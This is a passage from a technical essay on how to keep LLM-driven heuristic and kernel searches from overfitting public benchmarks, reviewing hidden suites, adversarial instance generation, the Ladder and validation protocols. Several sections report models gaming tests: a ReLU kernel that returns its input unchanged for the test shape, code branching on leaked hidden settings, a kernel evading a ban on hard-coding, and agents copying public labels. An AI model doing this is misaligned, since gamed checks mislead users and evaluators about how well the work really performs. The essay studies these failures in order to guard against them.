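2. They compute features of each instance that might affect its difficulty. For bin packing, these could include the average item size relative to the bin and the spread of sizes.
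3. Software selects the most informative features and uses them to place every instance on a flat map. It also draws a boundary beyond which no instance can exist, based on the upper and lower limits of the features.
4. A machine-learning model marks each algorithm's footprint, the region where it is likely to perform well.
5. The researchers look for empty regions inside the boundary, generate instances to fill them, and repeat the analysis.

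A tester could mark the public instances on such a map and place the shifted sets at increasing distances from them. The five Weibull lists used to develop FunSearch's packing rule would probably form one tight cluster. Two programs with the same average can have very different footprints, for example if one is moderately good everywhere and the other excels only near the public instances.

*instancespace* (2025) provides a Python version of the software and lists earlier uses in knapsack problems and sports timetabling. *Travelling Salesman Problem*, from the University of Melbourne's online library MATILDA, gives an example that combines random 100-city instances with others evolved to be hard or easy for two particular heuristics. Evolved instances help find weaknesses, but averaging them with ordinary ones would produce a figure that doesn't describe any real user's workload.

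The map depends on the features, and choosing them takes expert knowledge. Adding new instances can change the selected features and therefore the axes. Generating instances for the empty regions is specific to each problem, so Smith-Miles and Muñoz left it out of their automated toolkit.

Features also offer a way to check whether a fresh set matches the public one. In *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models*, Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues (2024) tested whether four collections of mathematical functions differed, by comparing the distances between instances in different collections with the distances within each collection. They also trained models to predict how well an optimiser would do. When the test found no difference between two collections, a model trained on one usually predicted about as accurately on the other.

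A pass on this test is weak evidence if the sets are small, and three of the four collections had 30 functions or fewer. The result can also depend on how one scales the features. For one pair of collections, the p-value was 0.005 when one collection set the scale and 0.205 when the other did. A known generator or a clear record of where the data came from is still better assurance.

### Keeping the suite hidden

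A hidden set works only once, because developers who see the result, revise the program and test again on the same instances can overfit to them as they would to public ones. Even without revisions, someone who scores ten equally good versions on 196 hidden instances and reports the best will overstate its quality by about 0.55 points if s is 5, which is more than half of the one-point difference the suite was large enough to detect.

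The safest procedure is to freeze the program before generating the hidden instances, as some contests do, because nobody can leak instances that don't exist yet. A company can do the same by freezing the code and testing it on next month's orders.

Classic benchmark libraries are convenient, but their best solutions are public, so a model may have memorised them and an agent with internet access can download them. Lv and colleagues removed travelling-salesman instances that appeared in both their public and held-out sets, but this check cannot show what a model has memorised.

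A tester can disguise a library instance without changing its difficulty. In a routing problem, renumbering the cities or mirroring the map leaves every distance the same. In a flow shop, reversing the order of the machines does not change the best possible finishing time, because any schedule can be run backwards. A program that looks up a stored solution would probably do much better on the original than on the disguised copy. Equal scores rule out only simple lookups, because a more sophisticated program could still recognise the instance from its set of distances.

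Hidden settings can also leak through the task description. Gallego made this mistake in three cryptographic tasks and then used it for a controlled experiment. Three models worked on each task twice, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting removed from everything they could see, with the same scoring both times. The table shows each final kernel's speed on the hidden setting relative to the starting kernel, first with the setting disclosed and then with it removed. "Branch" marks kernels with separate code for that setting.

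| Task | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hashing | 14.03, then 15.95 | 14.30 (branch), then 11.01 | 10.49 (branch), then 10.53 |
| Kyber transform | Wrong output, then 2.29 | 0.54, then 2.17 | 2.31 (branch), then 0.68 |
| WOTS hash chain | 17.43, then 16.82 | 16.33 (branch), then 20.32 | 20.90, then 20.79 (branch) |

All four branches written when the setting was disclosed disappeared when Gallego withheld it. The number of kernels that passed the hidden test rose only from seven to eight of nine. In the hashing task, the hidden setting used the same core calculation as the measured settings, so general code was fast enough and the branches had been unnecessary.

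The Kyber task was different because its hidden setting changed the arithmetic. GPT-5.5's kernel passed when the model had access to the setting, but ran more slowly than the starting kernel when the model did not. Gallego concludes that the leak had concealed a failure to generalise. This is plausible, but it rests on one search per condition, and the other two models' kernels for the same task improved when the models no longer had access to the setting. The disappearance of the branches is stronger evidence than this one change in speed.

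Even with the description removed, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the hidden setting of the WOTS task, a 32-byte hash length. This length is in a published standard, so the model could guess it. It tuned the code equally well for the other lengths, and the gain was real. But a hidden setting from a short, well-known list is a weak test, because a program can have a branch for every entry and still fail on any other value.

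Gallego therefore advises choosing unusual sizes. Two of the hidden tests caught special-case code only because their grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two. In scheduling, where benchmarks often use 20, 50 or 100 jobs, a hidden suite could use 73 or 137. Changes to the statistics of the data, such as the spread of processing times, are even harder to anticipate with special-case code.

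Rules in the task description do not replace these precautions. The sumcheck task description prohibited hard-coding the settings. The winning kernel did not break this rule, because it read the value at run time and then branched on it.

The agent still has to know what the program is for. A description can state that factories have between 5 and 60 machines without revealing which machine counts the test will use. If the agent then makes the program work well across the whole range, it has done what the user wanted.

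## Which choices in the search and its feedback limit overfitting?

A hidden suite reveals overfitting only after the search has ended. The most dependable ways to prevent some of it during the search are to use more instances and to keep a few back for choosing the final program. Adding difficult instances can prepare a program for distribution shift, though the headline figures overstate how well this works. Limited feedback, early stopping and explicit instructions each help against only some causes of overfitting.

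### More instances, used more carefully

Using four times as many instances halves the amount by which luck inflates the score, but each score then takes four times as long to compute. Extra instances help with distribution shift only if they are varied, as the failure of FunSearch's Weibull rule on larger bins showed.

If an instance generator exists, the search loop can draw new instances in every round. In the earlier example, the loop tested 40 useless changes with half a point of noise each, and keeping those that seemed to help inflated the score on a fixed set by about 8 points. New instances each round would reduce this to about 0.4 points, because only the last accepted change would still benefit from luck. The loop has to rerun the current program on each new sample, because its old score came from instances that may have been easier. This doubles the computation if each round tests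 one new program, but adds little if each round tests twenty.

Alternating between subsets of 20 fixed instances gives much weaker protection, since a long search will use all of them many times.

Racing saves computing time by dropping weak candidates early. The standard example is irace, a package for tuning solver settings that López-Ibáñez and colleagues described in 2016:

1. It draws a group of candidate settings.
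2. It runs all of them on the same instances, one instance at a time.
3. After the first few instances, five by default, a statistical test compares the results, and irace drops the candidates that are clearly worse.
4. It repeats the test as more results arrive, until few candidates are left or the budget runs out.
5. It draws the next group from settings close to the survivors.

Running 100 candidates on 60 instances would take 6,000 runs. If a race drops 80 of them after five instances, the total falls to 1,600, and the saved time can be used to test on more instances. Racing does not stop overfitting by itself, because the survivors are still selected on the same public set. It can also drop a good program too early if the first five instances happen to be alike. Gideoni and colleagues tested a similar method, an evaluation cascade, which adds repeated runs rather than instances.

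### A separate set for the final choice

A validation set is a group of instances kept out of the search and used only to choose between a few finished programs. Luck in the search inflates these programs' public scores but not their validation scores.

This protection weakens as the validation set is used for more choices. Suppose there are eight validation instances and each program's own deviation is 5 points. Choosing the best of three equally good programs then inflates the validation score by about 1.5 points. If a script checks the validation score after each of 100 rounds and saves the highest scorer, the inflation can reach 4.4 points, even if the agent never learns the scores. A validation set that influences many decisions becomes another public set, as does a hidden suite that developers test on repeatedly.

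Setting instances aside for validation leaves a smaller development set, and removing eight of 20 raises the inflation during the search by 29%. MOSAIC, one of the systems described below, chooses its final rules on separate validation instances, but no experiment isolates this step's contribution. The best evidence comes from model tuning, where Schneider and colleagues found that repeated cross-validation made overtuning less likely.

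### How RAISE searches for difficult instances

Validation instances from the same source cannot reveal a weakness that appears only elsewhere. *RAISE* tries to find such weaknesses during the search. For bin packing, it works as follows:

1. The search starts with five public lists and keeps a population of ten rules. A language model combines and modifies the rules, and those with the best scores survive.
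2. Every five generations, RAISE takes the current best rule and looks for lists on which it does badly. No language model takes part in this step.
3. It describes each candidate list by 18 numbers. Nine of them set how much of nine basic shapes, such as "mostly small items" or "two separate peaks", to mix into the average distribution of the public lists. The rest adjust the shapes and the list's length.
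4. It measures how far the new distribution lies from the closest public list. If the distance exceeds a limit, ε, it moves the distribution straight back towards that list until the distance equals ε.
5. It generates a list from the distribution and runs the rule on it. Starting from eight candidates, it recombines and mutates the most damaging ones for four generations.
6. It adds the worst list to the instance set and re-scores all ten rules on the larger set. The language model then resumes its work.

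The stated aim is to get the best result on the worst list within the limit. The search instead scores rules by their average over the enlarged set, because scoring by the minimum let single outliers determine which rules survived.

The final rules were tested on 95 datasets (60 for packing, 20 for job shops and 15 for vehicle routing). The datasets covered five distributions of item sizes, processing times or customer demands. The table gives the average number of excess bins in packing.

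| Rule | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| EoH | 7.9% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| EoH-S, best single rule | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| RAISE | 2.7% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

RAISE avoided EoH's large losses and beat best fit on the longer lists. On the other two problems, RAISE and EoH differed little. RAISE's job-shop schedules were 0.1% shorter than EoH's with 10 machines and 1.2% shorter with 20, while EoH did slightly better in routing with 15 vehicles.

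According to the abstract, earlier methods "degrade by up to 19×" under distribution shift. This figure is EoH's excess on one set of exponential lists, 5.303%, divided by RAISE's excess on the same lists, 0.273%, rather than a comparison of one rule's results before and after a shift. Best fit's excess there was 0.300%, so the ratio mostly reflects how badly EoH did.

The choice of ε also matters. On lists of 5,000 items with a capacity of 200, the four values tested gave average excesses of 2.86%, 1.67%, 2.02% and 1.93%, against 1.95% for best fit. The main results use the value that gave 1.67%. Someone without these test results could easily have picked a value that did no better than best fit. Three of the five test distributions (uniform, normal and triangular) also closely resemble some of the nine basic shapes, so RAISE's designers had partly anticipated the shifts.

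Without the search for difficult lists, RAISE's average excess over all packing sets rose from 1.95% to 3.60%. That version is nearly the same method as EoH, which had an excess of about 5.45%. Because two such similar searches differed by almost two points, we can't tell how much of RAISE's 1.65-point improvement comes from the difficult lists.

The extra resources required are modest. *RAISE* estimates about 17,900 runs on single instances, compared with 5,000 for EoH, and a language model cost of about $1.80, almost the same as EoH's.

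### Wider searches for weaknesses

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) uses an analysis tool to search for the inputs on which a heuristic performs worst. Its system, Robusta, starts from a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The heuristic sends small demands along their shortest paths and then routes the rest optimally. It fails when many small demands use up capacity that a few large ones need.

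Robusta finds inputs on which the heuristic and the optimal solution make different choices, identifies those differences, and has a language model turn them into suggestions. It can also divide the inputs into regions and develop a rule for each. For the region where inputs have a few large demands, its rule places the large flows first.

On this one problem, the worst case of the resulting heuristics was about 28 times better than FunSearch's. Like RAISE's 19, this figure comes from comparing two methods on selected hard inputs and is not the improvement a user would usually get. A test on a larger network is easier to interpret. The original heuristic's worst result was 46% below the optimum, and a heuristic developed on a smaller network reduced this gap to 27% without further changes.

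The main difficulty is the analysis, because the tool needs a mathematical model of the heuristic and language models could not supply one for each new program. Karimi and colleagues therefore computed hard inputs only for the original heuristic and reused them throughout the search. A long search could overfit to those inputs too.

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) evolves instances and rules together. It sorts instances into a grid by measured features, such as the pattern of distances between cities. Each cell holds up to three instances and the rule that does best on them. In every round, the system picks pairs of rules from distant cells. A language model writes code that generates instances on which one rule beats the other, and an evolutionary loop increases the difference. The system adds the new instances to the grid, and the model writes rules for the regions they expose.

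All the travelling-salesman searches used public instances with 50 cities. With GPT-5-nano, and taking the best of five rules on each test instance, MOSAIC had a gap of 5.03% with 50 cities and 10.96% with 200, while EoH-S had gaps of 5.51% and 14.05%. MOSAIC's lead was therefore larger with 200 cities, although its own gap more than doubled.

Keeping the instances fixed raised MOSAIC's average gap only slightly, from 9.57% to 10.24%. Replacing the grid with an ordinary population raised the gap to 13.12%. In these experiments, most of the benefit came from keeping different rules for different regions rather than from using new instances.

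The three systems differ in how unusual they allow an instance to be. RAISE stays close to the public lists, MOSAIC tries to cover every feasible combination of its features, and Robusta accepts any input that makes the heuristic perform badly. A wider search finds more weaknesses but may use the search budget on cases no user will meet. RAISE suits a user who expects small changes in demand, while Robusta suits a network operator for whom one hour of poor performance would do serious harm.

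### Evolving a set of rules

EoH-S, from Liu and colleagues, doesn't look for one rule that works everywhere. It evolves ten that cover each other's weaknesses:

1. It scores every rule on 128 lists and stores all 128 results instead of only their average.
2. To write a new rule, it either revises one good rule or takes the two whose results differ most and asks the language model for something unlike both.
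3. Ten new rules join the ten old ones.
4. It keeps the rule with the best average. Then it repeatedly adds whichever rule most improves the average of the best result on each list, until it has ten.

Suppose rule A has gaps of 1% and 5% on two lists, rule B has 5% and 1%, and rule C has 2% on both. C has the best average, and a near-copy of C with 2.1% on both lists would also rank above A and B, but it would add nothing to the set. EoH-S keeps A and B, and the average of the best gap on each list falls from 2% to 1%.

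On lists of 10,000 items to be packed into bins of capacity 200, the best of the ten rules on each list had an average excess of 0.14%, compared with 1.54% for best fit and 1.23% for FunSearch's top ten rules. On travelling-salesman instances with 500 cities, the gap was 11.1%, compared with 15.7% for FunSearch's top ten.

For the travelling salesman, a user can run all ten rules and keep the shortest tour, which takes ten times as much computation. In online packing, a user can't do this because items can't be repacked once the best rule is known. The 0.14% therefore depends on choosing the best rule for each list in hindsight. In tests by *RAISE*, the best single rule from EoH-S had an average excess of about 2.1%, the same as best fit. A user would need to predict which of the ten packing rules suits a list, and wrong predictions would reduce the gain.

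Small public sets are a further problem. With 128 lists, each of the ten rules can keep its place based on results from about a dozen lists, whereas with 20 it might do so because of one or two lucky results. The same caution applies to a successor, *EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026), where the best result on each training instance also guides the choice of parents, prompts and restarts.

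### Reporting less about each score

Another approach keeps the same instances but limits what the search learns from them. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015 for leaderboards in machine-learning contests. The Ladder reports a new score only if that score beats the best reported one by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds each new score it reports to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of 1 point and a best score of 70, a program that scores 70.6 is told 70, and one that scores 71.3 is told 71. This prevents entrants from accumulating many tiny improvements that are mostly luck.

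The example of 40 useless changes shows the drawback. In that example, the loop accepts a change only if it beats the current program by the margin.

| Margin | Useless changes kept, of 40 | Total inflation | Chance of keeping a true half-point improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8.0 points | 84% |
| 0.5 points | 6 | 4.8 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 1 | 1.1 points | 16% |

The largest margin removes most of the inflation but also rejects five out of six real half-point improvements. This makes it a poor choice late in a search, when most real improvements are small. A larger public set reduces the noise, which allows a smaller margin.

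Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm updates the best reported score only when a submission beats it by a set margin. They prove that this score is off by at most about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the score range, up to a constant factor, for n test examples and k submissions. With 1,000 submissions, the formula gives 12% of the range for 10,000 examples and 79% for 20. The guarantee is therefore useless for 20 instances, although requiring a margin still helps limit overfitting.

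The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues also published in 2015, uses an open training set and a guarded holdout set. For each program, it compares the average scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the guarded set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the guarded score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

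In a simulation, the labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set to pick promising variables still got an apparent accuracy above 60%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

This method also needs many instances. If the guarded set has ten instances and its average has a standard error of 1.6 points, a threshold of 1 point would often trigger by chance, and a threshold of 5 points would miss most overfitting.

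We know of no trial of either method on heuristic search. Neither can protect instances that the agent can run itself, because the agent can compute its exact score on them. Both methods would need a validation set that the agent can't access and a separate program that scores heuristics on it.

The evidence is mixed on how much an agent's progress slows when it receives less feedback. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent wrote programs that find recurring patterns in DNA, with 15 synthetic datasets as the public set. With a simple prompt, the best public score averaged 0.861 when the agent received results for each dataset and 0.823 when it received only an overall score. With an elaborate prompt that required written hypotheses and predictions, the average was higher with only the overall score (0.843) than with results for each dataset (0.803). Each average comes from only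 ten runs, and a higher public score may be a result of overfitting.

Sun and colleagues' results support using feedback, since repeatedly refining a program did better on hidden instances than choosing among independent attempts. A sensible compromise is to report crashes, invalid solutions and timeouts in full, since an agent needs them to repair its code, but to give scores sparingly on any instances meant for choosing the final program.

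### When to stop

Smith also tested saved programs on 53 real genomic datasets, using AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. In one run, the score on real data rose from 0.816 at the start to 0.844 in the middle, then fell to 0.699 while the public score kept rising. Three systems that evolve code showed a similar decline. Their mid-run programs scored about 0.85 or 0.86, but final programs with nearly perfect public scores either scored only 0.58 to 0.60 or found no patterns.

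Synthetic and real DNA differ, so this decline combines overfitting with distribution shift. It can also occur without a long series of revisions. Smith collected two pools of independent programs and chose the one with the best public score from each. Choosing among more programs helped in one pool but led to worse results on real data in the other, because a single badly flawed program had the top public score there.

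The study therefore gives no number of rounds after which to stop, but its results suggest that a public score far above what independent attempts achieve is a warning sign. Although such a score may be a real advance, somebody should inspect the code before continuing. Public and real scores rose together up to a public score of about 0.87, roughly the best that any independent attempt reached, and diverged above that. Fifteen independent attempts used about 15 million tokens, compared with 111 million for one run with the elaborate prompt.

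Checking a validation set after every round would make its scores an unreliable guide to performance on new instances. It is much safer to save the program at a few points fixed in advance, such as a third of the budget, two-thirds and the end, and compare those versions on the validation set once.

### What the prompt reveals

Some overfitting occurs even when the model sees no scores. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, asked seven models to write GPU kernels in a single attempt, without feedback. For ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if it has the test's shape. The standard test inputs were never negative, so the output was correct, and the kernel appeared to run 374 times as fast as the reference.

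The hidden tests multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the ReLU shortcut. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures on 11.6% of the problems to code that relied on the standard input values. They kept the input shapes the same because they regard code written for a known shape as legitimate optimisation.

An input-blind prompt leaves out the shapes and values of the test inputs, so a model lacks the information it needs for such a shortcut. Gallego's paired searches support this, since the branches for disclosed settings disappeared once the description withheld those settings. But an agent with access to the instance files can read the same information there. Hiding too much can also rule out useful specialisation, for example when the finished program will only ever process one shape.

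### Do instructions work?

Two studies appear to give conflicting evidence on whether instructions prevent exploits. In AgentPressureBench, where agents could copy the public labels, the share of exploitative runs fell from 100% to 8.3% when Chen and colleagues explicitly banned such exploits. In Gallego's sumcheck task, however, the winning kernel complied with the wording of a ban on hard-coded settings but still defeated its purpose.

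The two rules differ in what they forbid. The rule against copying labels forbids a single, recognisable act, and an agent that obeys it can still raise its score by training a better model. The sumcheck rule was meant to ensure good speed on every setting, but it ruled out only one of the many ways code could miss that goal. Code tuned to the measured value scored higher, and the search kept it.

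Chen and colleagues also counted forbidden acts, whereas Gallego tested performance on a hidden setting. An agent could obey the ban on labels and still overfit through 30 rounds of public scores. The ban was tested under unusually exploitative conditions, with a starting rate of 100%, compared with 30% in the main benchmark. The 8.3% rate may be imprecise, since it is what one run in twelve would give.

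A ban is worth including because it takes only one sentence, but it works best against deliberate shortcuts. A testable requirement is more useful for everything else. An agent can obey "Do not hard-code the number of machines" and still neglect its general routine. Requiring it to "beat the starting program for any number of machines from 5 to 60" prevents this, as long as the scorer tests numbers across that range.

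### A protocol for 20 instances and no generator

Suppose a company has 20 past scheduling problems and will use an agent to try to improve its existing scheduling program. The following procedure combines the measures above and requires moderate resources, but no published study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Split the instances.** Use 12 for development and eight for validation, and keep near-copies, such as neighbouring days from one plant, on the same side. Store the eight where the agent cannot read them.
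2. **Write the task description.** State the range of sizes and conditions the program must handle, along with the time and memory limits. Ban stored solutions and special cases for individual instances. Decide now how large a gain would justify replacing the existing program.
3. **Run three separate searches.** Start each with a fresh agent, and compare programs on the same instances and random seeds. Try each new version on four varied instances first and drop it if it is clearly worse. Otherwise run all 12, and accept the change only if the average improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired differences.
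4. **Make altered copies of the 12.** Remove a fifth of the jobs, merge two job lists or slow down one machine. Use the copies to look for invalid schedules, timeouts and large losses against the existing program. They are too closely related to the originals to count as extra evidence of an average gain.
5. **Choose once.** Take one program from each search and read its code for special cases. Then run the three programs and the existing one on the eight validation instances.
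6. **Freeze the result.** If anyone revises a program after seeing the validation scores, the eight instances become development instances.

Eight instances are enough to confirm only a large gain. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, each program's measured lead over the existing one has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A 2-point lead could easily be luck, especially for the best of three programs, while a 5-point lead would be fairly convincing.

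With more computing time, the company can repeat the whole search five times, leaving out a different four instances each time. Every instance then serves once as a test, which reduces the standard error to roughly 1.1 points. The results estimate how well the search procedure works rather than how good one program is. Each repetition needs an agent with no memory of the others.

New orders will eventually provide the hidden instances that the company lacks. Until there are enough, it can run both the old and new programs on every order and use the better valid schedule, so a wrong choice of program wastes only computing time.
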